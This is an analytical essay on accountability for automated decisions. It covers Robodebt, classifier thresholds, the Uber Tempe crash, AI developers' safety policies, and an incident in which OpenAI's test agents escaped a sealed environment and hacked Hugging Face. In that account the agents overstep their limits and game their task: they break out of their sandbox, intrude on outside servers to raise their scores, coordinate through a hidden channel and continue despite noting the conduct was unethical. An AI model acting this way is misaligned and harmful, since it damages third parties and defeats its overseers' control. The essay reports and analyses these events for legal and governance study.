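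Programmers can end up with more discretion than anyone intended. If a rule depends on whether a user has named a place, a programmer has to decide whether "the mall" counts. That decision, right or wrong, applies to every user, while a reviewer's would apply to only one. From 2015 the Australian government used a scheme known as Robodebt to find people who had received too much welfare. It took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Someone who earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits, appeared to have earned $1,000 a fortnight all year, and so to owe money back. A royal commission later called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". The software had applied its rule correctly, so the blame lay with the people who chose the rule or kept it.

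A company could instead use a learned classifier, which is software that has found patterns in examples that people labelled. The classifier scores each conversation, and the company refers every one above some threshold to the police. Nobody wrote down what makes a conversation dangerous, so the discretion is now partly with the people who labelled the examples and partly with whoever set the threshold.

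Setting a threshold looks like a technical job, but it involves a judgement about harm. Let *p* be the probability that a user is dangerous, *M* the harm of missing a dangerous user, and *F* the harm of reporting a harmless one. Reporting does less harm on average when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which means when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If missing a dangerous user is nine times as bad as reporting a harmless one, the company should report anyone with a probability above 10%. A threshold of 50% is right only if the two mistakes are equally bad. Software often uses 50% by default, so an engineer who doesn't change it may have treated a killing as no worse than a needless visit from the police, probably without noticing. The company's decisions can also change unintentionally. If engineers retrain the classifier and it gives lower scores to vague threats, the company will report fewer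 of them at the same threshold.

People give an AI agent a goal and some tools, and the agent, not an employee, chooses the steps. An agent asked to find out whether a flagged user is dangerous might search his public posts, but it might also write to him posing as a friend or guess the password to his email.

| Pipeline | Where the reviewer's discretion went | Who holds it now |
|---|---|---|
| Written rule | The wording of the rule and its translation into code | Executives and programmers |
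| Classifier with a threshold | The labelled examples and the threshold | Whoever labelled the examples and set the threshold |
| AI agent | The goal, tools, limits and monitoring | Whoever sets these and can stop the agent, though no person chooses each step |

Staff discretion is the freedom to choose among actions the company's rules permit. An automated agent can do whatever its tools and barriers allow, which may be much more than its instructions permit. If a company tells an agent not to guess passwords but doesn't block it from doing so, the company is relying on the agent to follow instructions.

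### The argument for a responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that machines which learn can cause harm for which nobody is to blame. Andreas Matthias made the argument in *The responsibility gap* (2004), and it runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to blame someone for what a machine does only if she could foresee and control its behaviour well enough.
2. Neither the maker nor the user of a machine that learns can foresee and control its behaviour well enough.
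3. So it is unfair to blame either of them.
4. It makes no sense to blame the machine.
5. So there is nobody whom it is fair to blame.

Robert Sparrow gave the argument its best-known example in *Killer Robots* (2007). In it, an autonomous weapon deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could choose the wrong targets, and the commander who sent it out didn't choose this one. Punishing the machine would be pointless, because it can't suffer. Sparrow concluded that armies shouldn't use such weapons, since a just war requires that somebody be responsible for the deaths.

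The argument does not apply to software that executes a written rule, because the people who wrote the rule can work out what the software will do. It partly applies to a classifier. Nobody can say in advance which dangerous users a classifier will miss, but a company that tests it will know roughly how many, and can decide whether that number is acceptable.

But the first two premises are both plausible only if "well enough" means something different in each. A farmer who leaves a gate open by a main road can't foresee which car will hit his cow, but he is still to blame for the crash. Most philosophers require only that harm of that general sort was foreseeable, as in the case of the manager who didn't call the police. Nobody can predict exactly what a machine that learns will do, but its makers may still be able to foresee the general sort of harm. If the programmers in Sparrow's example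 gave a warning, they did foresee it.

The usual reply is that people are responsible for deploying the machine. If the commander had reason to think the weapon might bomb surrendering soldiers, he is to blame for risking their lives, although he never chose the target. But if everyone tested the weapon carefully and had excellent evidence that it made fewer such mistakes than human pilots, no one may be to blame. Sparrow would say that this is what is wrong with using it. Yet if using the weapon was the best way to protect soldiers who surrender, it is hard to see what the commander should have done instead, or why having no one to blame would be a reason to send the pilots.

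### Treating people and machines as partners

Sven Nyholm thinks the argument goes wrong by imagining a machine that acts alone. In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018), he accepts that automated systems can be agents of a limited kind, but argues that they nearly always act together with people who set their goals and supervise them, so the right question is who has the senior role in the partnership. The driver mainly has that role if he or she is supposed to watch the road and take over, but if the car leaves its passenger nothing to do, the role more likely belongs to the company that monitors the car and updates its software.

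This works well where someone is supervising. If nobody is watching, calling the arrangement a partnership may credit people with control they have given up. Nyholm could answer that a supervisor who stops watching is still the supervisor, and may be to blame for stopping. That seems right, but then any blame is for deploying the pipeline and not monitoring it, as in the simpler reply.

Christian List argues in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems can function as moral agents or somebody has agreed in advance to take over their liability. The second option is available now. If an AI developer had to accept liability for everything its agents do before it could switch them on, there would always be someone to pay. There might still be nobody to blame, because a developer can accept liability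 without having done anything wrong.

The American legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis goes further in *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020). He starts from a thought experiment by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers about Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. Otto looks up a museum's address as automatically as other people recall it, so Clark and Chalmers think the notebook is part of his mind. Diamantis thinks a company's software can be part of the company's mind for similar reasons. Otherwise a company could avoid liability for any crime that requires knowledge or intention by using software to do the work of the employees who would have had that knowledge or intention.

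His theory suits a classifier that a company uses every day. If the software scores a user as extremely dangerous and the company's systems routinely act on such scores, it would be strange for the company to claim it didn't know because no human had opened the file. The theory seems to fit less well when an agent does what its company has forbidden and conceals it. Otto trusts his notebook and uses it for his own purposes, but if a burglar wrote a false address in it, we wouldn't say that Otto had changed his mind. The agent's action is a little like the burglar's entry, even though the company built the agent.

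### Whose judgement the software stands in for

Under Ludwig's account, a proxy's act counts as somebody else's. Software also raises a separate question about whose judgement it is supposed to express. In *Technology as Moral Proxy* (2015), the engineering ethicist Jason Millar discusses implanted defibrillators, which give a failing heart an electric shock. A dying patient may not want any more shocks, so a device that keeps giving them follows someone else's judgement, perhaps her doctor's or the manufacturer's, on a question that was hers to answer.

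The philosopher Johanna Thoma shows in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (2022) that what software should do can depend on whom it acts for, even if everyone has the same values. Suppose a rescuer can either save one person for certain or take a 50% chance of saving three. Many decent people would choose the certain rescue. If software faces the same choice in 1,000 separate emergencies, always choosing the certain rescue saves 1,000 people, while always gambling saves 1,500 on average and very probably between 1,400 and 1,600. Software that acts for each rescuer might reasonably avoid the gamble, but if software acting for the rescue service did so, it would save about 500 fewer people.

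The flagged-account company would face this question when it trained its classifier. The obvious training data is its ten reviewers' past decisions. Eight of the ten closed most of their serious flags, partly because they were short of time, so the classifier would learn mostly from them and repeat their hasty decisions, even though the time pressure no longer applied. If the company used only the careful pair's decisions, it would keep the benefit of their judgement after they resigned, which it couldn't do when it relied on the pair themselves. The measure would then be much more clearly the company's, because it had chosen whose judgement to copy. The pair would deserve some credit for the threats the software caught, but no blame if the company later applied it to conversations in a language they had never read.

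### The safety driver and Uber

Companies often keep a person in an automated pipeline to catch the software's mistakes. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who has little control over such a system but takes the blame when it fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the human operator protects the technology and its makers. If the flagged-account company hired one reviewer to approve 2,000 of the software's decisions in an eight-hour day, she would have about fourteen seconds for each, yet the company could tell the police that a trained employee had checked every case.

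Uber's test car in Tempe, Arizona, is the usual example. On the night of 18 March 2018, it struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel, and her job was to watch the road and take over if the software failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and then as a bicycle, and each time it discarded its record of her movements, so it couldn't predict where she was going. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, the software predicted a crash. It then waited a second to brake, because Uber had added a delay to stop the car from reacting to false alarms. Uber had also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car.

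Vasquez was looking down for much of the trip, and the NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was that she was distracted by her phone. It thought that if she had been watching the road, she would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least hit her less hard. But it also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its drivers weakly and failing to deal with the boredom of watching a machine that usually works. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of employees in each car from two to one. Managers could check videos of drivers at work but rarely did.

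The legal results divided responsibility much less evenly than the findings did. In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor announced that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family for an undisclosed sum within two weeks of the crash. It stopped testing in Arizona and later sold its self-driving division.

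Vasquez doesn't fit Elish's description perfectly, because she had a brake pedal and a reason to use it. Her conduct deserved blame, but Elish's idea explains why the blame stopped with her. A prosecutor can easily describe a driver who looked at her phone, whereas the removal of a second employee, the unwatched video and the one-second delay were separate choices by people who may never have met, and no crime in Arizona law obviously covered them. Uber's decision to rely on one person's unbroken attention was also a safety decision. Under the test for measures that rest on discretion, Uber gave her the task but did very little to check that she could do it or was doing it.

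### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with no one in a role like Vasquez's. It had relaxed the safeguards that normally prevent the models from carrying out cyberattacks, and ran the test in an environment that was supposed to be sealed off from outside computers. The agents got out and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, apparently in search of data that would improve their scores. Mondaq (2026) reports that they took roughly 17,000 actions in under two days, or more than one every ten seconds.

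OpenAI accepts that its agents attacked Hugging Face. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes the company as calling the attack a "warning shot" and describing "dangerous actions that no human directed". Nobody has produced evidence that a person at OpenAI told the agents to carry out the attack. But OpenAI's statement is about the attack, and people did direct the test, choosing the models, the goal, the weakened safeguards and the environment.

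It is harder to say whether the attack itself was OpenAI's act. The document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave forbids such conduct, so the agents broke the company's rules, as the mole did in causing BP's imaginary oil spill. But unlike the mole, they were pursuing a goal OpenAI had given them, a high score. In French's terms, they had a version of the company's reason but had not gone through its procedures.

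Pettit's comparison with the boiling flask gives a stronger argument for attributing the attack to the company. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, reports that a complaint alleges about 1,200 agents communicated through a hidden channel and about 700 of them joined the attack. If hundreds of agents took part, the attack was not the work of a single odd agent, and the test conditions seem to have made something like it likely. But 700 agents are weaker evidence about the company than 700 employees who each agreed to a burglary would be. Agents that run on the same models and exchange messages are less independent than those employees, so their behaviour may be closer to one choice repeated many times. Even if the conditions made an attack likely, OpenAI is to blame for it only if someone there could have found that out.

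### If the agents had been employees

At a Senate hearing in the autumn, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, suggested taking the long reports on the incident and replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". He said the result would read like an indictment containing the defendant's own confession (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*).

The test helps counter the passive language companies use to describe their machines. It shows that the agents' outward conduct was the kind the law takes seriously. But an employee has intentions for which a court can convict her and, often, her employer, so the test assumes what is in dispute. If a dog's owner reports that it bit a postman, replacing "dog" with "gardener" makes the report describe an assault, but that does not mean the owner has admitted to one.

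In *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil makes the same comparison to explain why the legal results differ. If a human employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise, Weil says, OpenAI would be vicariously liable, however carefully it had hired and trained her. But an AI system isn't an employee, and the law doesn't treat it as a person with duties to others, so it can't commit a wrong for which OpenAI could be vicariously liable. Hugging Face would have to prove that negligence by OpenAI or its human staff caused the damage.

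If the law did give AI systems such duties, Weil thinks OpenAI would probably be liable. He compares a nightclub bouncer who breaks a customer's arm while throwing him out with one who leaves the door to assault a romantic rival. The club is liable for the first assault but not the second. OpenAI's agents used unlawful means to do their task, so they resemble the first bouncer. By the same reasoning, Weil says, a developer would probably not be liable if its system pursued an unintended goal it had picked up in training.

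That exception would be a mistake. The nightclub isn't liable for the romantic assault because the bouncer's jealousy came from his personal life. The grudge of the auditor who leaked Morrisons' payroll was also personal. A model has no source of goals outside the company that trained it, so if it develops a strange goal, that goal came from its training. Under the exception, a developer would be less liable the worse it was at controlling its models' goals.

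For now, Weil would prefer to hold developers of the most advanced AI strictly liable for the damage it causes, which doesn't depend on treating AI systems as employees. The same rule applies to people who keep wild animals or use explosives. They must pay for the damage these cause even if they took every reasonable precaution, because the activity stays dangerous anyway. Strict liability would spare victims from having to prove what a careful developer would have done, when the developer holds the evidence. Weil would add compulsory insurance, and punitive damages in some cases, because an escaped AI could do more damage than any developer could pay for.

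Weil wrote in July that OpenAI's precautions were not obviously careless, but the case for negligence has become stronger since OpenAI published a technical report at the end of August. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes a complaint based largely on that report and an independent one. The complaint alleges that agents had first reached the internet in May, and that OpenAI took a compromised piece of software offline on 5 July and resumed the tests two days later. If that is true, restarting was a separate safety decision, and a more revealing one than the original choice to relax the safeguards. If the person who restarted the tests thought she was dealing with an ordinary software fault, she made a mistake, perhaps a careless one, but if she knew that the agents had been getting out and had no good reason to think they couldn't do it again,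 she knowingly risked other people's computers.

### What counts as intending a break-in

Carelessness is not enough for a criminal charge under the main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which applies to people who *intentionally* access a computer without authorisation. OpenAI's staff intended the agents to attack the targets in the test but, on the known facts, did not intend them to attack Hugging Face. Leonard Bailey, who used to head a cybersecurity unit at the US Justice Department, told Johnson that he would not be considering a charge under the Act as it stands.

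Mondaq is more optimistic about a prosecution, because one part of the Act covers anyone who "recklessly causes damage". A prosecutor could argue that it was reckless to run a capable hacking model with its safeguards off and a link to the outside world. But under that provision, recklessness is enough only for the damage. The defendant must still have accessed the computer intentionally, and nobody can find that intent here.

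The precedents Mondaq cites have the same limitation, because in each case somebody chose the computers that the software entered, even if the consequences came as a surprise. In 1988 a graduate student named Robert Morris released a program that copied itself across the early internet and crippled thousands of computers. He hadn't meant to do so much damage, but he did mean his program to enter computers he had no permission to use, and an appeals court upheld his conviction. In a case against Porsche, the company had deliberately sent a remote update that owners said damaged their cars' equipment, and a judge let the claim proceed.

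Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, also doubts that a criminal case would succeed. He told AFP that a company would have to be "at least reckless", which he explained as being substantially certain that the crime would occur and going ahead anyway (*When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, The Straits Times). This is stricter than the usual definition in American criminal law, which is consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Near-certainty is usually the standard for acting knowingly. A developer that thought there was a one-in-ten chance of a break-in, and ran the test to save a week, would be reckless under the usual definition but not under Calo's.

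Calo adds that it will be easier to show that later incidents were foreseeable, now that some have happened. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, thinks that only the first company could say it didn't know its agents might do this, and that a repetition would be at least "knowing". That goes too far, because a car manufacturer knows that some of its customers will kill people but doesn't knowingly kill them. If a company knows that agents sometimes escape and takes no better precautions next time, its knowledge is strong evidence of recklessness or negligence. To show that it knowingly broke into a particular computer, a prosecutor would need someone who knew, or was practically certain, that the agents would enter computers without permission.

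Diamantis's theory could avoid this problem, because the agents' records could then show what the company was thinking. Bot Mutiny quotes the complaint as alleging that some agents described their conduct in their reasoning as "out of scope and unethical". If the agents were part of OpenAI's mind, OpenAI knew that it was doing wrong. But no human at the company had read those words at the time, and convicting OpenAI on that basis would condemn it for thoughts that its staff would have stopped if they had seen them. The staff's failure to check the agents' reasoning is a better ground for blame, and it doesn't depend on a theory of extended minds.

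### Section 1714.46 and what a plaintiff still has to prove

Since 1 January 2026, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code has limited the defences available when AI is alleged to have harmed a plaintiff. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI may not argue that it "autonomously caused the harm". The section, passed as Assembly Bill 316, covers both the company that built a chatbot and a shop that uses it.

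The section stops a company from defending itself by saying that its AI agent acted on its own, but it doesn't create a new kind of liability. It doesn't turn the agent into an employee or make the agent's acts the company's own. Somebody who sues for negligence in California must still show that the company owed a duty of care, that it fell short of it, and that this caused the damage. The company can still use other defences, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. For example, it can argue that it took every reasonable precaution and that nobody could have foreseen what happened, even though the same facts may also support the barred defence.

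The first lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack relies on this section. In July, Hugging Face's chief executive said his company would not take legal action at that time. On 29 September, a small non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, decided it was important that "somebody do it", according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026).

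LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer-crime law, which forbids anyone to "knowingly" access a computer, or cause one to be accessed, without permission. It brings the claim under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private parties sue over unlawful or unfair business practices. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, quotes LASST's allegation that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". LASST is asking the court to forbid OpenAI to access other people's computers without authorisation, directly or through its agents, and is not seeking damages.

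LASST has to overcome three difficulties, and section 1714.46 helps with none of them directly.

LASST must show that it suffered an injury of its own. As far as it knows, no AI agents have hacked it, but it says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public about the incident. This argument has some support, because California's Supreme Court held in 2023 that a doctors' association could sue an insurer under the same law after diverting staff time to oppose the insurer's policy. But section 1714.46 concerns AI that caused "a harm to the plaintiff", and OpenAI could argue that the agents harmed Hugging Face, not LASST, which chose to hold the briefings.

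The section prevents OpenAI from pleading that its agents acted autonomously, but LASST must still prove that the offence was committed "knowingly". Wilful blindness, which the US Supreme Court described in a patent case as believing that something is very probably true and deliberately avoiding confirmation, could substitute for knowledge. LASST would then need evidence that somebody at OpenAI believed the agents were very probably getting into other people's systems and deliberately avoided finding out. The alleged restart on 7 July is the obvious place to look for that evidence. LASST's claim that OpenAI's practices were *unfair* may be easier to prove, since it doesn't depend on showing a crime.

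LASST wants an order that would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly" causing such access. If that word means a person must have known, the next escape might not break the order, because OpenAI would say again that no human directed it. An order to keep such tests off any computer with a route to the internet would be much easier to enforce.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, called the Hugging Face incident "serious" but said the lawsuit was "completely without merit". News outlets had reported no ruling in the case by early December.

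### California's own case

A second lawsuit avoids several of these problems. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the same Unfair Competition Law and for creating a public nuisance. A state can bring such a case without showing that it lost money. California alleges that OpenAI had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it ignored obvious signs of their escape in the weeks before the attack (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026). The state wants civil penalties and a court order to change OpenAI's practices. It also wants OpenAI to give up profits from those practices (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

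Bonta's argument depends little on whether the agents had intentions. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he dismissed talk of rogue AI and called the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that put growth ahead of safety. This is the legal version of the reply to Matthias, since it blames the people and the company that set up the tests. It also resembles the Australian rule that a company's culture can show what it intended, although Bonta claims only that the culture made the attack predictable. None of this is established. A court will have to decide whether OpenAI's staff received warnings that they should have understood at the time, and knowing how the tests ended makes it easy to assume they did.

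OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a challenge that "every major AI lab" has identified. It pointed to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has since strengthened. The reply may not help OpenAI much, because if the whole industry knew that agents behaved like this, the company can hardly say that the attack was unforeseeable. It would be in a better position if the other companies learned of the problem only afterwards, and there is some evidence that they did. Anthropic, a rival developer, went back through its records and found that its own models had broken into three organisations. Mondaq says that OpenAI's disclosure prompted the search.

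Legislators could settle who pays without waiting for either court. Weil describes bills in Rhode Island and New York that would make even a careful developer liable if its AI did something that would be a civil wrong for a human, provided no user or intermediary had intended the conduct or been negligent about it. In Congress, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025, ten months before the attack. It would let people sue AI developers under product-liability rules, for instance over a defective design. That might help someone harmed by a released chatbot. It is less clear that it would help Hugging Face, because product liability normally concerns things a company has put on the market, and OpenAI's agents were in an internal test.

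## How AI developers assign safety decisions

California blames OpenAI's internal culture for the attack on Hugging Face, a claim that may be hard to prove. It is easier to find out who was supposed to make the company's safety decisions, because the largest AI developers publish documents that assign them. These documents are the closest thing outsiders have to French's organisation chart and recognition rules. A reader who knows who had the authority can notice when somebody else used it, though the documents don't show who actually made the decisions.

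### Who may approve a model

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test new models for abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as helping somebody make a biological weapon. If a model has such an ability, someone must decide whether the safeguards are good enough. The rules for that decision are in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3, September 2025).

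| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer | Staff who report on the model's abilities and safeguards | In-house experts who draft a Risk Report | Staff who write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable |
| Adviser | Safety Advisory Group | Staff reviewers and usually outside experts | None named |
| Decider | The chief executive or someone he designates | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | An "appropriate" governance body |
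| Overseer | The board, which can reverse decisions, and its Safety and Security Committee, which can review them | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | In-house councils |
| Room for judgement | Whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Whether the benefits justify the risk | Whether the safety case is adequate |

OpenAI's chief executive can decide without hearing from the Safety Advisory Group, and the company's Preparedness Framework states that the group cannot "filibuster". The company's leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms, so a member who keeps recommending delay has reason to worry about not being reappointed. The board has real power over a decision only if it learns of the decision before anyone is hurt.

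At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include approving decisions about developing and deploying models, so in principle the officer could block a release that the chief executive wants. But the policy has no procedure for a disagreement between them, and most employees would find it hard to refuse the person who runs the company. The board and the Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors, normally receive the Risk Report after the officer and the chief executive have approved it. When outsiders have to review a report, they get 30 days to comment, so the model may be in use before they finish.

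Google DeepMind is the vaguest of the three about who decides. An earlier version of its framework, from February 2025, gave examples of bodies that might approve a plan, such as the company's AGI Safety Council, but didn't name anyone who would make the final decision. The company presumably knows who that is, but after a disaster, an outsider following Thompson's advice to look for particular officials wouldn't know which ones to look for.

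All three leave the decider with a judgement that test results cannot settle. If a model helps one novice in fifty with a dangerous experiment, somebody still has to decide whether that is too many. This is discretion in Dworkin's weak sense, since there is a standard and the decider can misapply it. A supervisor can check a reviewer's decisions by reading a sample of closed flags every week, but hardly anyone checks a chief executive's decisions that regularly. Of the five questions about measures that rest on discretion, the one about correcting bad decisions is therefore the hardest to answer well for decisions made by a chief executive.

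### Who may stop a training run

Decisions about release have clearer owners than decisions about training. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model needed extra safeguards during development only if it had reached or was likely to reach Critical, the highest level of danger. The Hugging Face attack showed that a model can do damage during a test, before anyone proposes to release it.

OpenAI has been adding rules since then. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, proposes that developers have structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. The company was still working on a framework to make this official. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described one safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before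 release. It added that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. Like the "may" in the flagged-account company's handbook, this one makes the review optional.

OpenAI has also made it faster to stop a model. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a "control room" can halt a model's further output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. This is useful, but somebody must have the authority to give that order and be willing to give it at any hour.

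Charts like these also go out of date. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, issued in May 2026 to meet legal requirements, lists the company's Head of Preparedness among the people who may propose changes to the document. In August, OpenAI dissolved the Preparedness team and gave its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press reports. Other teams may do the work just as well, but anyone relying on the May document would have to find out who now does the Head of Preparedness's job.

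### When a promise binds the company that can rewrite it

Thomas Hobbes thought that nobody can be bound only to himself, because whoever creates such an obligation can also cancel it. A company's published safety policy seems to be an obligation of this kind. If a test goes badly, the company can change the policy and release the model within days without breaking a promise.

Hobbes argued that no one can bind himself, because he could release himself at will. This argument works less well for a company than for a person, because changing a company's rules can take several people. At Anthropic, neither an engineer nor the chief executive can release themselves from the Responsible Scaling Policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The policy therefore binds each of them individually,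 even though together they could rewrite it. It binds them less firmly when the people who approve changes want the same things as the people who propose them.

The timing of publication also matters. Anthropic promises to publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect, so a change can take effect the day it is published. OpenAI promises to publish material changes to its *Frontier Governance Framework* within 30 days of making them, so the public may learn of a change up to a month later. A company that wanted to bind itself more tightly could publish any weakening of its policy 60 days before it took effect. It could still change its mind, but it could not weaken the policy immediately when it was most tempted to.

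Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in less than five months. Many changes were harmless, and some tightened the rules, such as one in April 2026 that gave the Trust the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report. A change in May 2025 looks worse. Anthropic amended a footnote so that its "ASL-3" security standard no longer had to withstand any sophisticated insider, and eight days later it launched Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. It reasoned that few employees could steal a model and that the danger lay mostly in large numbers of people using one. That may well be right, but because the change came so soon before the launch, Anthropic can't expect outsiders to assume that it had this reason before it decided to narrow the standard.

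OpenAI wrote in its 2025 framework that it expected to update the document before any of its models became Critical. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August that a rewrite was under way. Two weeks later, OpenAI designated its model Astra as Critical for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*, apparently before finishing the rewrite. Doing so would not have broken a commitment, because OpenAI had only stated an expectation.

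### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the central commitment in Anthropic's first policy was to pause development and deployment if the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, however, if the company couldn't introduce the required safeguards at once, it would reduce the risk to "acceptable levels" by other means until it could.

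Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the unconditional promise. Anthropic argues that the danger depends on what every developer does, so a careful developer that stops alone may achieve nothing. Developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the careful developer could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic admits that this hasn't happened yet, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. It now separates what it will do regardless of other developers from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following the recommendations alone.

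The argument resembles the excuse that Thompson rejects, "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." But Anthropic makes the stronger claim that stopping alone could make things worse. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a catastrophe is 10% if two developers both carry on and 2% if both pause. Anthropic's argument holds only if the chance rises above 10%, say to 12%, when only the careful one pauses. That could be true if Anthropic's research makes everybody safer. But its own models are dangerous too, and the other developer might slow down a little without a competitor close behind. If the chance would then be 8%, a lone pause is worth making. The dispute is largely about whether a lone pause would raise or lower the risk, and Anthropic has a large financial interest in the answer.

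Critics also objected to losing a clear threshold. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, told *Time* he was concerned that without one, the danger could rise gradually and no single moment would set off an alarm. Another objection is that the competition was foreseeable. A promise to pause is needed mainly when rivals are catching up and a pause would hurt the company, so a company that withdraws the promise for that reason abandons it in the very situation it was made for. Anthropic can fairly reply that an honest statement of what it will do is better than a promise it expects to break. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that by November the company was facing mounting criticism from the AI safety community, which had once been its closest ally.

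Anthropic replaced the pledge with promises that depend on its competitors. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a model that can automate AI research, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

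Neither of these promises applies if Anthropic can't tell how far behind its rivals are or how careful they are being, so in that case it is free to carry on. If two companies each wait for strong evidence of the other's caution before pausing, neither may ever pause. It would be safer for Anthropic to pause unless it had strong evidence that its rivals would not.

The policy partly addresses this problem. If an argument about other developers' risks plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the decision, in addition to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. This extra approval is sensible because a company can nearly always argue that its rivals are worse.

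OpenAI has a similar exception. It may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, but only if it has rigorously confirmed what the rival did, thinks the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announces the change publicly, and stays more protective than the rival. With three developers this could still go wrong, since each could be only slightly more protective than the next.

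### Signatures, endorsements and pauses

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", a public letter about the speed of AI development. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it separately.

An employee who signs the letter commits herself to a view. Her signature can't stop a training run, and even if every engineer at the company signed, the company would have decided nothing, because a letter isn't part of how it makes decisions. As the example of the release committee showed, a group can approve something that all its members oppose. Similarly, when someone with authority endorses the letter for the company, the endorsement is the company's even if most of the staff think it foolish.

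A signature still changes the signatory's position, because she can no longer say that the danger never occurred to her, and colleagues who want support for an objection know to approach her. But it doesn't excuse her if she then works on a run she thinks is reckless, just as arguing against a release doesn't excuse a board member who then votes for it.

A company can endorse a letter calling for an industry-wide slowdown without stopping any of its own work. It may sincerely want the whole industry to slow down, yet continue at full speed because the industry hasn't. The endorsement is only weak evidence of what the company favours, because it commits the company to so little.

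Statements by chief executives are harder to classify. In September, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's offer to let outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access. Outsiders could reasonably think he was speaking for OpenAI, so in agency law terms he had at least apparent authority. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. They will see unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, but their access depends on what each evaluation needs. In the newsletter post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the programme but argues that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge. If thezvi is right, the shortfall is OpenAI's as well as Altman's, because the company let him make the promise and then signed agreements that offered less.

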